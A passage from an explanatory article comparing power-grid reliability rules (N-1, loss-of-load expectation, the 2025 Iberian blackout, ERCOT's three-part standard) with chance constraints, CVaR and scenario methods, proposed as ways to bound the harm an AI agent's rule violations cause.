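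N-1 also makes it easier to decide who pays. A utility can show its regulator that if one line fails, a transformer will overload, and that a second transformer would prevent this. A risk calculation might instead show that the new transformer would save customers in three states an average of two megawatt-hours a year. The states would have to agree on what that energy is worth and who benefits before they could divide the bill. Operators in the survey doubted that they could explain a probabilistic rule to the public or justify its effects.

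The single-loss rule is also easier to check. An auditor can rerun a simulation to see whether a line stays within its limit, but may struggle to dispute an estimated failure probability of 0.0003. NERC grades planners' violations partly by how many categories of event they failed to study. Leaving out the single failures in category P1 counts as severe, while leaving out one of the other categories counts as moderate.

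Another reason may be that operators apply N-1 less rigidly than it is written. Seven of the nine operators sometimes used a stricter or looser version. One normally ignored the loss of two lines on the same towers, but counted it as a single failure during storms. Three had stricter rules for places such as major cities, and eight did not meet N-1 while switching equipment. Operators were already using their judgement to adjust the rule for probability and severity, which makes it hard for an outsider to know what the guarantee covers on a given day.

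### What N-1 missed in Spain and Portugal

At 12:33 p.m. on 28 April 2025, the electricity systems of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed. About 55 million people lost power (Bialek 2026, *The 2025 Iberian Blackout*). The trade publication Digital Substation reports that the grid had passed the operators' N-1 calculations throughout the morning.

The official investigation took almost a year. *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, summarises the findings of 49 experts from grid operators and regulators across Europe. They found that several problems with voltage control, rather than a single cause, combined to produce the blackout. It was Europe's worst in over 20 years and the first to begin with voltage that was too high.

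Voltage depends on reactive power, which is energy that flows back and forth between the grid and its equipment without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage nearby. In Spain, most wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in proportion to their output, whatever the voltage, so when they produced less electricity, they absorbed less reactive power and the voltage rose.

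About half an hour before the blackout, power on the grid began to oscillate. Operators stopped the oscillations by reconnecting lines and reducing exports, but both measures raised the voltage. They had also disconnected some reactors, which absorb reactive power, because the oscillations had been lowering the voltage. Staff had to switch the reactors back on by hand and ran out of time.

The collapse then took less than 90 seconds. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) gives the main steps:

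- At 12:32:57, plants producing 355 MW disconnected near Granada.
- At 12:33:16, another 727 MW disconnected near Badajoz.
- At 12:33:17, a further 928 MW disconnected across five provinces.
- At 12:33:19, Spain and Portugal began to fall out of step with the rest of Europe.

Each loss removed equipment that had been absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and more plants disconnected. Automatic load shedding, which operators rely on when other defences fail, is designed for a shortage of generation and could not stop the collapse. It made the voltage rise further, although Bialek reports that blocking it would not have prevented the blackout.

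The first large loss shows how a contingency could pass a standard check and still start a cascade. After the Granada plants disconnected, the voltage on the nearby transmission network rose from about 418 kV to 424 kV, according to Red Eléctrica's *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025). The Spanish limit was 435 kV, so the loss would have passed a simulation that checked only this voltage, but the next plants disconnected nineteen seconds later.

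Albustami and Taha (2025) explain the gap in *The Iberian Blackout*. Standard control-room checks cover flows and voltages on the transmission network once it has settled after a failure. They leave out the protective relays that disconnect a plant when the voltage inside it gets too high. That voltage can exceed the relay's setting while the transmission network outside is still within its limits. Engineers have traditionally worried more about low voltage, and TPL-001 reflects this. It specifically requires planners to include generators that would disconnect because of low voltage, but has no matching requirement for high voltage.

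Red Eléctrica, which operates the Spanish grid, argued that the event went far beyond what N-1 covers. It counted successive failures up to "N-12", from the oscillations to the loss of a nuclear plant. The company has an interest in this interpretation, and the count is misleading because many of the later items were power stations that disconnected as a result of earlier losses. N-1 is meant to prevent such knock-on failures. The oscillations and the poor voltage control beforehand are better evidence that conditions were outside those planners had assumed.

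The company's daily calculations also assumed that every power station would follow the rules on voltage control, as Red Eléctrica (2025) acknowledged when it presented the report, but some didn't. According to Bialek, a number of conventional plants absorbed less than 75% of the reactive power the operator had requested, and Spain had no penalty for falling short. Many plants also had protection settings that did not match the requirements. The experts did not assign legal blame. In April 2026 Spain's regulator opened investigations into Red Eléctrica and the large generating companies, but had not announced results when Bialek wrote in August.

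Planning for the loss of two or three components might not have helped, because the model used to check those losses would still have left out the relays. Albustami and Taha instead calculate the voltage at each relay in the moments after an event and predict which plants would disconnect next. They tested the method on four standard models and on a 2,000-node grid that reproduced the Spanish cascade. It flagged every event that led to further disconnections within the relays' reaction time. This is encouraging, but they designed the test after the blackout, when they already knew what to look for.

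North American planners are now extending their own list of events to plan for. *NERC Reliability Standard TPL-008-1* (Kang, 2025) explains that US regulators ordered a new standard for extreme heat and cold in June 2023 because TPL-001 did not cover them adequately. A list of separate equipment failures is a poor guide to weather that disables many generators at once.

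## What do chance constraints and CVaR each limit?

The N-1 rule doesn't account for how likely a failure is, and LOLE doesn't account for how much power customers go without. Since the late 1950s, mathematicians have developed more exact ways to limit an uncertain loss, mostly for industrial planning and finance. The same definitions work for an AI agent if someone can quantify the harm it does.

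### Four limits on a loss

Let L be the loss from one task, in dollars, deleted records or anything else a developer can count. Let t be the highest acceptable loss and ε the tolerance. The developer could promise any of the following:

- worst-case limit: L ≤ t under every condition in the uncertainty set, which is the list or range of conditions that the promise covers
- average limit: E[L] ≤ t, where E[L] is the expected value of L, its average over all outcomes weighted by their probabilities
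- chance constraint: P(L > t) ≤ ε, where P means probability
- CVaR limit: CVaR(L) ≤ t, where CVaR, the conditional value at risk, is the average loss in the worst fraction ε of outcomes

Mathematicians usually quote CVaR at level 1 − ε, so a tolerance of 1% corresponds to the 99% level.

The chance constraint came out of operations research. Charnes and Cooper (1959), in *Chance-Constrained Programming*, presented it as a tool for planning over time under uncertainty. Their *Deterministic Equivalents for Optimizing and Satisficing under Chance Constraints* (1963) describes the method as permitting violations "up to specified probability limits". This was attractive because a worst-case limit can be too expensive or impossible to meet. Campi and Calafiore, in *Decision making in an uncertain environment*, call ε, the permitted probability of violation, a "tuning knob". The lower the planner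 sets it, the closer the chance constraint comes to the worst-case limit.

A limit on value at risk (VaR), a measure used in finance, is a chance constraint. VaR is the smallest amount that the loss exceeds with probability at most ε, so requiring VaR to be at most t is the same as requiring the loss to exceed t with probability at most ε. For example, a bank whose VaR at the 99% level is $5 million has at most a 1% chance of losing more than that over the period the VaR covers.

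### Two policies with very different losses

Suppose a company can run a purchasing agent under one of two policies. Under policy A, the agent loses $2,000 in 1% of tasks. Under policy B, it loses $1 million in 0.5% of tasks. In all other tasks it loses nothing. The company sets t at $1,000 and ε at 1% per task.

| Limit | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case: never above $1,000 | $2,000, fails | $1,000,000, fails |
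| Average: at most $1,000 | $20, passes | $5,000, fails |
| Chance constraint: above $1,000 in at most 1% of tasks | 1%, passes | 0.5%, passes |
| CVaR: at most $1,000 | $2,000, fails | $500,000, fails |

Almost nobody would choose B, even though both policies meet the chance constraint and B breaks the $1,000 limit half as often. B looks safer by this measure because the constraint ignores how far a loss goes above t.

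The limit on average loss rules out B in this case only because the $1 million loss is fairly common. If that loss happened in 0.05% of tasks instead, B's average loss would be $500 and B would meet the limit, but its CVaR would still be $50,000. This is why *Risk-Averse Markov Decision Processes* (Khojaste, Pearce and colleagues, 2026) uses CVaR to plan backup generation for wind power instead of only minimising the average cost.

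An older objection to chance constraints is that they ignore what happens after a violation. *Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming* (1981) compares them with stochastic programming with recourse, which includes the corrective steps a planner can take once the outcome is known. It concludes that chance-constrained programming is "seriously deficient" as a way to model practical decisions. The objection is a good one for an agent that deletes records, because a chance constraint counts one violation whether staff restore the record from a backup in five minutes or lose it permanently. A CVaR limit can reflect the difference, but only if whoever defines L subtracts what people can recover.

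### How the CVaR formula works

CVaR looks awkward to calculate, because it seems to require finding the worst fraction of outcomes first and then averaging over it. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, found a formula that does both at once:

CVaR(L) = the minimum over a of { a + (1/ε) × E[max(L − a, 0)] }

It helps to think of a as a reserve that the company sets aside before the task.

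- max(L − a, 0) is the part of the loss that the reserve doesn't cover, or zero if the reserve covers everything.
- E[…] averages this uncovered part over all outcomes, including the many in which it is zero.
- 1/ε, which is 100 for a tolerance of 1%, scales the average up, because the uncovered losses all fall within a small fraction of outcomes.
- The minimum means that the company picks whichever reserve makes the total smallest.

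Raising the reserve by $1 adds $1 to the first term. It also reduces the second term by P(L > a)/ε, since it covers $1 more of the loss in every outcome where the loss exceeds a. This lowers the total as long as P(L > a) exceeds ε, so the best reserve is the one where that probability falls to ε, which is the VaR. With that reserve, the second term equals the average uncovered loss in the worst fraction ε of outcomes. Adding the reserve back gives the average loss in those outcomes.

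For policy A, any reserve a between zero and $2,000 gives a total of a + 100 × 0.01 × (2,000 − a), which equals $2,000. For policy B, the total is a + 100 × 0.005 × (1,000,000 − a), or 500,000 + a/2. This is smallest when a is zero, so the CVaR is $500,000.

The 1999 paper defines CVaR as the average of all losses at or above the VaR, and assumes that no single loss amount has a probability above zero. Policy B violates that assumption. Its VaR is zero and no loss is below zero, so the definition would average over all tasks and give only $5,000. Counting only losses strictly above the VaR would give $1 million. The average over the worst 1% of tasks is actually $500,000, because half of them lose $1 million and half lose nothing. *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 2002) extends the theory to losses like these. Anyone calculating CVaR from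 a finite list of test results needs this version.

To estimate CVaR from test results, an analyst replaces the expected value in the formula with the average over the tests. If the loss is a linear function of the decision, finding the decision with the lowest CVaR then becomes a linear program, which computers can solve quickly even when it is very large. VaR is much harder to minimise because it can have many local minima, which are decisions that any small change would make worse even though a better decision exists elsewhere.

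VaR can also mislead when risks are combined. Suppose the company runs three agents under policy B, and their losses are independent. Each has a VaR of zero. The chance that at least one of them loses $1 million is 1 − 0.995³, or about 1.5%, which is above the tolerance, so the VaR of all three together is $1 million. Three departments running one agent each could therefore all report no risk while the company exceeds its limit. Rockafellar and Uryasev report that Artzner and colleagues raised this objection to VaR in the late 1990s. Artzner and colleagues called a risk measure coherent if it meets several conditions, including that the risk of a combination never exceeds the sum of the separate risks. CVaR is coherent. For the three agents together it is about $1.01 million, less than the $1.5 million sum of their separate CVaRs.

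### Why a CVaR limit implies the chance constraint

If the average of the worst 1% of losses is at most $1,000, the loss can't exceed $1,000 in more than 1% of tasks. Otherwise all of the worst 1% of losses would exceed $1,000, and so would their average.

Nemirovski and Shapiro (2006), in *Convex Approximations of Chance Constrained Programs*, prove it in a way that also shows where the extra caution comes from. In the notation used here, the proof has three steps:

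1. Suppose CVaR(L) ≤ t. Then some reserve a satisfies a + (1/ε) × E[max(L − a, 0)] ≤ t, which rearranges to E[max(L − a, 0)] ≤ ε(t − a).
2. Assume a is less than t. Whenever L exceeds t, the fraction max(L − a, 0)/(t − a) is greater than 1, and otherwise it is at least zero. Its average is therefore at least P(L > t).
3. Putting these together, P(L > t) ≤ E[max(L − a, 0)]/(t − a) ≤ ε, which is the chance constraint.

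If a equals t, step 1 says that the average loss above t is zero, so the loss never exceeds t at all.

Step 2 makes CVaR more cautious than the chance constraint. A chance constraint counts every loss above t as 1. The fraction that replaces it keeps growing with the loss, and it is also above zero for losses between a and t, which are within the limit. Nemirovski and Shapiro showed that the replacement behind CVaR is the least cautious in a family of replacements that keep the problem convex, which roughly means that a mixture of two acceptable plans is also acceptable.

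How much stricter a CVaR limit is than a chance constraint depends on how the losses are distributed. If they follow a normal distribution, both VaR and CVaR equal the average loss plus a multiple of the standard deviation. At a tolerance of 1%, the multiples are about 2.33 for VaR and 2.67 for CVaR, so meeting the CVaR limit amounts to meeting a chance constraint with a tolerance of about 0.4% instead of 1%. This modest tightening adds little protection in the normal case, because a normal distribution makes disasters far worse than the ordinary bad outcomes extremely unlikely.

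The CVaR limit is much stricter for large losses like policy B's. When an agent loses a fixed amount s with probability p, and p is no more than ε, its CVaR is p × s/ε. Keeping this at or below t requires p ≤ ε × t/s, so the permitted probability falls as the loss grows. Policy A would meet the limit if its $2,000 loss happened in at most 1 in 200 tasks, half as often as now. Policy B would meet it only if its $1 million loss happened in at most 1 in 100,000 tasks, 500 times less often than now.

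A worst-case limit implies all the others, but only if the uncertainty set includes everything that can happen. If the set covers 99.9% of outcomes, the worst-case limit guarantees a chance constraint with a tolerance of 0.1%, but it doesn't guarantee any CVaR limit, because losses in the remaining 0.1% of outcomes could be any size. The Iberian blackout was a loss of this kind, outside the conditions that the N-1 checks covered.

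### When every violation counts the same

Many safety rules are yes-or-no. Either the agent sent the confidential file or it didn't. If L is 1 when the agent breaks the rule and 0 when it doesn't, and p is the probability of a violation, then

CVaR(L) = the smaller of 1 and p/ε

Suppose an agent breaks a rule with probability p, and each outcome scores 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. CVaR at tolerance ε is the average score over the worst fraction ε of outcomes. If p is at least ε, all of those outcomes are violations and CVaR is 1. If p is smaller, violations make up a share p/ε of them and the rest score 0, so CVaR is p/ε. With a tolerance of 1%, an agent that breaks the rule in 0.2% of tasks has a CVaR of 0.2.

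A limit on this CVaR adds nothing to a chance constraint. For example, requiring the CVaR to be at most 0.5 is the same as requiring p to be at most half of ε, which a developer could do by lowering the tolerance in the chance constraint. CVaR becomes useful only when someone grades violations by severity.

The severity grades also need to be far enough apart. On the scale that Rabanser and colleagues used, the worst violation counts only four times as much as the mildest. A CVaR limit on that scale could hardly distinguish an agent that occasionally sends a refund to the wrong card from one that occasionally wipes the customer database. Measuring harm in money or deleted records gives a wider scale, but many harms have no obvious unit. Someone has to decide how many lost records are as bad as one leaked medical file, and that decision can greatly change the CVaR result.

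### Limits on each rule and on all rules together

An agent usually has to follow several rules at once. A developer can limit the probability of breaking each one:

P(the agent breaks rule j) ≤ εⱼ, for every rule j

Or the developer can limit the probability of breaking any of them:

P(the agent breaks at least one rule) ≤ ε

Miller and Wagner introduced the joint version in 1965, in *Chance Constrained Programming with Joint Constraints*. It limits the probability of breaking any of the rules, which is a stronger guarantee than applying the same limit to each rule separately. Suppose an agent has ten rules and breaks each in 1% of tasks. If the violations are independent, the agent breaks at least one rule in 9.6% of tasks. If no two violations ever happen in the same task, the figure is 10%, and if all ten always happen together, it is 1%. Someone who knows only the ten separate rates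 can't tell which figure is right.

*Tuning-Based Algorithms for Chance-Constrained Optimization in Power Systems Applications* (Hou, 2023) gives the example of a power line with an upper and a lower limit on its flow. If planners hold each limit to a 1% violation probability, the line can be outside its range 2% of the time, because the flow can't be too high and too low at once and so the two probabilities add. Operators care whether the whole system is within its limits, so a joint constraint is closer to what they want.

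Joint constraints are harder to solve because the answer depends on how violations overlap. The standard shortcut is to limit the sum of the separate probabilities, since the probability of breaking at least one rule never exceeds that sum, whether or not the violations are independent. To keep the joint probability at or below 1%, a developer can allow each of the ten rules 0.1%. The same shortcut converts a limit per task into one per action. If a task takes 40 actions and the limit is 1 violation in 10,000 tasks, a limit of 1 violation in 400,000 actions is strict enough.

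Splitting the allowed risk equally among the rules can be stricter than necessary. If the ten violations always happen together, each rule could have had the full 1%, so the developer has been ten times too strict. An equal split may also be a poor choice when some rules are much harder to follow than others. Nemirovski and Shapiro point out, however, that letting the computer choose the shares makes the problem nonconvex, so it is no longer guaranteed to find the best solution efficiently. Engineers use search methods instead. In Hou's test on a model of a local distribution grid with solar panels, adjusting one safety margin for all rules met the limits on breaking each rule but not the joint limit on breaking any of them. Giving each rule its own share of the risk met the joint limit.

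Separate limits are still useful because they can differ between rules. Under a joint limit, a task in which the agent uses the wrong date format counts the same as one in which it pays a fraudster. A developer could set one joint limit for the serious rules and a looser joint limit for the rest.

### Turning random scenarios into a guarantee

In practice, a planner often doesn't have the known probabilities assumed so far, only a sample such as past forecast errors, recorded faults, or simulator output. *The Scenario Approach to Robust Control Design* (Calafiore and Campi, 2006) showed how to get a chance constraint from such a sample. The planner draws N scenarios at random, finds the best plan that obeys the rule in all of them, and ignores all other possible scenarios.

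Suppose a company wants to set a reserve that covers all but the largest 1% of losses. It looks at 688 past losses and sets the reserve equal to the largest. The reserve is too small only if all 688 losses fell outside the worst 1%. The probability of that is 0.99⁶⁸⁸, or about 0.1%, so the company can be 99.9% confident that its reserve is large enough. The calculation does not depend on the shape of the loss distribution.

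A plan with more adjustable quantities can fit itself more closely to the scenarios, so it needs more of them. Campi, Garatti and Prandini (2009), in *The scenario approach for systems and control design*, give this formula:

N ≥ (2/ε) × (ln(1/β) + d)

Here d is the number of quantities the planner can adjust, and ln is the natural logarithm. With N scenarios, the planner can be at least 1 − β confident that the plan breaks the rule with probability at most ε. The number d appears because at most d of the scenarios determine a feasible plan. *Random Convex Programs* (Calafiore, 2010) explains that removing any other scenario would leave the solution unchanged.

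The number of scenarios the formula requires depends much more on the tolerance than on the confidence level. In an example by Campi and colleagues, engineers design a device that cancels noise in a system whose characteristics they know only roughly. With three adjustable quantities, a tolerance of 1% and β at 1 in 10 billion, they need 5,206 scenarios. Relaxing β to 1 in 10,000 would save only about half of these, because β enters the formula through a logarithm. Tightening the tolerance from 1% to 0.01% multiplies the number by 100, to about 520,000.

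Newer formulas require fewer scenarios. With ten adjustable quantities, a tolerance of 1% and β at 1 in 10,000, an earlier formula from Campi and Calafiore requires 12,459 scenarios, and the 2009 formula requires 3,843. The 2009 formula follows from a bound in Campi and Garatti (2008), *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Robust Convex Programs*. That bound is exact for one class of problems, so it can't be improved for convex problems in general, and there is little room to reduce the number of scenarios further without new assumptions. *Reduced Sample Complexity in Scenario-Based Control System Design via Constraint Scaling* (2024) presents a method that requires far fewer scenarios at very low tolerances, but it applies to a particular type of constraint and needs some conditions on the distribution.

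Nemirovski and Shapiro compared the scenario approach with other methods on an invented investment problem. An investor divides $1 between cash and 64 risky assets, and wants the highest profit that the portfolio will reach with 95% probability. They also used the Bernstein approximation, which replaces the excess loss in the CVaR formula with an exponential function. It is more cautious than CVaR but easier to calculate when the uncertain quantities are independent.

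| Method | Profit on $1 | How often 10,000 simulations fell short |
|---|---|---|
| Most that any portfolio could achieve | at most 8.0 cents | – |
| Bernstein, adjusted after testing | 6.9 cents | 4.3% |
| Scenarios, adjusted after testing | 6.7 cents | 4.0% |
| Bernstein | 5.9 cents | 0.2% |
| Scenarios (14,684) | 5.6 cents | 0.1% |
| Worst-case limit | 0 cents | – |

The worst-case investor holds only cash, because no mix of the risky assets guarantees a profit. The two unadjusted methods allow some risk, but far less than the investor had accepted. The scenario portfolio fell short in 0.1% of simulations, when the tolerance was 5%. Nemirovski and Shapiro recovered much of the lost profit by loosening each method, for example by using 550 scenarios instead of 14,684, and checking the result by simulation. This works for a tolerance of 5%, but for very low tolerances the simulations take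 too long.

The scenario approach controls how often a plan breaks the rule but not how badly, although *Worst‐Case Violation of Sampled Convex Programs for Optimization with Uncertainty* also derives a bound on the size of the violation. The formula requires a convex problem, so it can't be applied directly to training a neural network. Even if it could, d would be in the billions.

The scenarios must also come from the conditions the plan will face. Campi and colleagues acknowledge that the probabilities in such studies sometimes reflect how important the designers consider each situation, not how often it occurs. In the noise example they sampled evenly across a range of possible systems, so the 1% is a share of that range. If most real systems lie in the bad 1%, the device will fail most of the time.

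### When the probabilities themselves are uncertain

A distributionally robust constraint deals with this problem by requiring the limit to hold for every probability distribution in a set D:

P(L > t) ≤ ε, for every distribution in D

If D contains a single distribution, this is an ordinary chance constraint. If D contains every distribution over the uncertainty set, it includes those that make one condition certain, so the limit must hold under each condition separately, which makes it a worst-case limit. For any D in between, the guarantee holds for the worst distribution in D but is still probabilistic about outcomes.

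Nemirovski and Shapiro derive a bound that illustrates how a little knowledge about errors can greatly reduce the safety margin needed. Suppose a grid operator relies on 100 solar farms, and each forecast can be wrong by up to 1 MW in either direction. If the operator knows nothing else, it needs a reserve of 100 MW, the same as under a worst-case limit. If it also knows that the errors are independent and average out to zero, the bound gives a reserve of √(2 × ln(1/ε) × 100) MW, where ε is the tolerated probability of a shortfall, whatever the exact distribution of each error. The reserve is then about 30 MW at a tolerance of 1% and about 53 MW at one in a million.

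Most of the saving comes from the errors being independent. If one bank of cloud can cover all 100 farms, every farm's error could be +1 MW on half of all days and -1 MW on the rest. Each error still averages zero, but the operator again needs 100 MW.

Another way to define D is to start from a reference distribution, such as the one in the developer's tests, and include every distribution that makes no event more than k times as likely as it is under the reference. Nemirovski and Shapiro show that the robust constraint then reduces to an ordinary one with a tolerance of ε/k, as long as ε is no more than 1/k. So a developer who wants a tolerance of 1% in use, and thinks any event might be up to five times as common in use as in testing, should aim for 0.2% in testing.

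CVaR is the same kind of calculation. At a tolerance of 1%, it equals the highest average loss under any distribution that makes no event more than 100 times as likely as the reference distribution does. For policy B, the worst such distribution raises the probability of losing $1 million from 0.5% to 50%, and the average loss to $500,000. A CVaR limit is therefore a limit on average loss that allows for some error in the probabilities.

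Power engineers have begun to combine these tools. In *Bridging probabilistic forecasts and power system optimization considering uncertainty*, Ding (2023) planned the operation of several linked microgrids (small local grids). The plans had to satisfy a joint chance constraint under the worst distribution in a set of possible distributions of solar forecast errors. An evolutionary algorithm, which improves solutions by repeated variation and selection, divided the permitted risk among the individual constraints. On new data, the plans were reliable and less cautious than those from the other methods Ding tried.

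Solar forecast errors come from the weather, which does not react to the operator's plan, whereas a fraudster can adapt messages to exploit a purchasing agent. If a sentence found in one in a million ordinary messages makes the agent pay a false invoice, the fraudster can include it in every message. The developer would then need k to be a million, which would shrink the tolerance in testing by the same factor. It may then be easier to seek a worst-case limit on what the agent can pay.

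## What do grid standards look like when written as chance constraints or CVaR?

The N-1 standard limits the worst case, and the one-day-in-ten-years standard limits an average. Neither is a chance constraint, although each implies one under certain conditions.

### Translating the two traditional rules

Let C be the list of contingencies, x the operating plan, and L(x, c) the largest overload, in megawatts, that follows contingency c. N-1 then reads:

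L(x, c) ≤ 0, for every c in C

The list is finite, so an engineer can check the rule by running every case. The rule doesn't mention probability, but it implies a chance constraint whose tolerance is the probability of an event that isn't on the list. Suppose a grid has 1,000 components, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing in a given hour, independently of the others. Two or more fail together in about 0.5% of hours. If the grid passes N-1, no single failure overloads it, so the probability of an overload is at most 0.5% an hour. If a storm makes each failure ten times as likely, that upper bound rises to 26%. An explicit chance constraint would keep the tolerance fixed, so the operator would have to change the plan.

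For one day in ten years, let N be the number of days in a year with a shortage. The standard is:

E[N] ≤ 0.1

A chance constraint would instead limit P(N ≥ 1), the probability of any shortage. If a region exactly meets the standard, averaging 0.1 shortages a year, and shortages arrive independently, it has about a 10% chance of at least one shortage in a given year and a 63% chance of at least one in ten years.

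Shortages tend to cluster, because a heat wave or a freeze lasts for days. If a region has five shortage days in a row once every 50 years, its LOLE is still 0.1, but the chance of any shortage is 2% in a year and 18% in ten years. The probability of at least one shortage day can't exceed the expected number of shortage days, so an LOLE of 0.1 implies a chance constraint with a tolerance of 10% a year. But a region could meet that constraint and still have an LOLE of 2, if each year it had a 10% chance of 20 shortage days and otherwise had none.

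### What LOLE leaves out

LOLE counts a brief, small shortage the same as a long, severe one. Stenclik (2024), in *New Resource Adequacy Criteria for the Energy Transition*, a report for ESIG, compared three recent American shortages:

| | California, August 2020 | Texas, February 2021 | Southeast, December 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days with a shortage | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Hours | 6 | 71 | 7 |
| Energy not supplied (MWh) | 2,700 | 990,000 | 40,000 |
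| Largest shortfall (MW) | 1,072 | over 20,000 | 5,400 |

LOLE would be 0.1 days a year if the California shortage happened every 20 years, or the Texas shortage every 40 years, and there were no other shortages. The average energy not supplied would be 135 MWh a year in the California case and 24,750 MWh in the Texas case, about 180 times as much. Stenclik thinks a repeat of the Texas storm every 50 years would obviously be unacceptable, even with no other shortages in between. LOLE would then be 0.08 days a year, which is within the standard.

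This mattered less when most shortages were alike, because planners could treat LOLE as a rough guide to the energy customers would lose. Batteries make it a less reliable guide. A four-hour battery can prevent a short shortage on a summer evening but not a long one in a winter freeze, so the shortages that remain are larger. In a simulation of PJM's grid with an LOLE of 0.1, summer had 67% of the shortage days but winter had 68% of the unserved energy, so the choice of metric would change which season a planner mainly prepares for.

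ESIG's task force also objects that planners treat the standard as a line between adequate and inadequate even though reliability is a matter of degree. In many regions the level has not changed for decades, and regulators often set it without comparing its costs and benefits.

The task force's preferred addition is expected unserved energy, the average amount of electricity a year that customers want and do not get. It gives more weight to larger shortages and is easy to convert into money. It also depends less on how a model uses batteries, as a study of the Texas grid by EPRI illustrates. The researchers ran the same simulation three times and changed only the schedule for discharging the batteries:

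| Battery schedule | LOLE (days a year) | Hours of shortage a year | Unserved energy (MWh a year) | Largest shortfall (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge as soon as a shortage starts | 0.08 | 0.23 | 725 | 9.0 |
| Make the shortage shorter | 0.10 | 0.39 | 725 | 6.3 |
| Make the shortage shallower | 0.11 | 0.56 | 725 | 4.3 |

Customers lose the same amount of energy under all three schedules, but the grid passes the one-day-in-ten-years test under two of them and fails it under the third. The schedule that fails has the smallest peak shortfall and is probably the one an operator would prefer.

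But expected unserved energy is an average too. Stenclik cites a study of Great Britain that held expected unserved energy constant while adding wind farms. Days with a shortage became rarer, but the shortages were longer and deeper. The task force therefore recommends using at least LOLE and expected unserved energy together, along with some indicator of the worst outcomes and an economic justification for the level chosen. Whichever limit is hardest to meet at a given time then determines how much capacity the region needs. In an informal ESIG poll of about 175 specialists, 75% preferred a combination of measures. The respondents were ESIG's task force, its webinar audience and a professional working group, so the poll is weak evidence of what regulators, who would have to adopt the change, would prefer.

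### NERC's new thresholds

NERC has moved part of the way. NERC's *2025 Long-Term Reliability Assessment* (2026) rates a region as high risk if any of these applies in the next five years:

- it expects more than 2.4 hours of shortage a year
- it expects more than 0.002% of the year's electricity demand to go unserved
- it misses the target set by its own regulator or grid operator

A region is at elevated risk if it stays within those limits but its expected shortage is at least 0.1 hours or 0.0002% of demand, or if it would run short in plausible extreme weather. NERC found 13 of 23 regions at elevated or high risk.

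The hours and energy tests can give different results. For 2029, NERC projects 3.64 hours of shortage in Texas, well into the high-risk range, but unserved energy of 0.0019%, just under the limit. When reserve margins and probabilistic results conflict, NERC gives priority to the local target, and most local targets are still one day or one event in ten years.

NERC's Mark Olson told Power Magazine that the high-risk criteria "generally align with a one-day-in-10-year threshold". For the hours limit, that alignment seems to come from mistakenly converting a tenth of a day into 2.4 hours, eight times the hours of shortage in the PJM simulation. Both of NERC's new numerical measures are also averages, so neither limits how bad a rare shortage can be.

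### The Texas standard

Texas went further in September 2024, when its utility commission adopted a standard with three criteria for the grid run by the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT). ERCOT's *Reliability Standard* (2026) describes it as the region's first framework for measuring reliability. The rule, in the Texas Administrative Code's *Reliability Standard for the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) Region*, requires ERCOT to test the grid by simulation. Let N be the number of shortages in a simulated year, D the length of the longest one in hours, S the most load shed in any hour, and M the most load that operators can safely rotate.

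| Criterion | Requirement | In notation | Type of limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | On average, at most one shortage in ten years | E[N] ≤ 0.1 | Average |
| Duration | Under 12 hours, with a 1% exceedance tolerance | P(D ≥ 12) ≤ 1% | Chance constraint |
| Magnitude | Below M, with a 1% exceedance tolerance | P(S ≥ M) ≤ 1% | Chance constraint |

The exceedance tolerance is the largest share of simulations in which a shortage may exceed the threshold. It applies to duration and magnitude but not to frequency, which is already an average. Since each simulation covers a year, a tolerance of 1% means about once in 100 years. An earlier proposal had a tolerance of 2.5%, or once in 40 years, and also limited the total unserved energy in a shortage. The final rule has no such limit, though ERCOT must report unserved energy.

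The frequency criterion uses the same number as the traditional standard but counts shortages instead of days, even though the rule labels it LOLE. The February 2021 disaster would count as one shortage, although it lasted four days.

Warnken (2024), who directs resource adequacy at ERCOT, explains in *Triple Metrics for Resource Adequacy* why ERCOT wanted limits on the size and length of outages. During a shortage, operators rotate outages so that no group of customers stays without power for long. They can rotate only a certain number of megawatts, so the size limit reflects a physical constraint. The 12-hour limit is a policy judgement about how long an outage customers should have to accept. Warnken rejected expected unserved energy as a criterion because, like LOLE, it is an average and cannot distinguish extreme shortages from ordinary ones.

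Stenclik's general argument for allowing some exceedances is that removing every risk would be prohibitively expensive, and also impossible because planners can't foresee everything. A limit with no tolerance would also work badly with random simulations, because the longest shortage tends to get longer as planners run more simulations. The same grid could pass with 1,000 simulations and fail with 100,000.

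ERCOT's public explainer leaves out the tolerance and describes the duration limit as a maximum "across all the simulated reliability outcomes", which would make it a worst-case limit. Under that description, a single 13-hour shortage in 10,000 simulations would violate the standard, but the actual rule allows shortages that long in up to 100 of those simulations.

It also matters what the 1% is a share of. Stenclik reproduces a 2023 ERCOT chart whose 1% line marks the worst 1% of shortages. If there is one shortage every ten years, the worst 1% happen about once in 1,000 years, a tenth as often as the rule permits.

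Whether the grid meets the standard depends heavily on the model. ERCOT must publish its assumptions for comment, including how many past years of weather it uses. In preparation for the first assessment, ERCOT weighted weather years differently to reflect increasingly volatile weather, shifted some winter storm risk into January, and lowered its estimate of how many failures weatherproofing power plants would prevent (Warnken and Olson, 2026, *NERC & ERCOT Reliability Assessments*). Each of these changes could affect how many simulations fall in the worst 1%. The choice of battery schedule could also decide whether the grid meets the magnitude limit, since changing the schedule more than doubled the largest shortfall in EPRI's study.

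The first assessment covers 2026 and 2029. In July, ERCOT (2026) said the assessment would be late because it needed a demand forecast that would not be ready until mid-August. If the grid fails the assessment, ERCOT must propose changes to the market and estimate their costs, but the commission can decide that no changes are needed. Exceeding the limits therefore triggers a review, so a planner could not treat them as hard constraints.

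### Why some planners want CVaR

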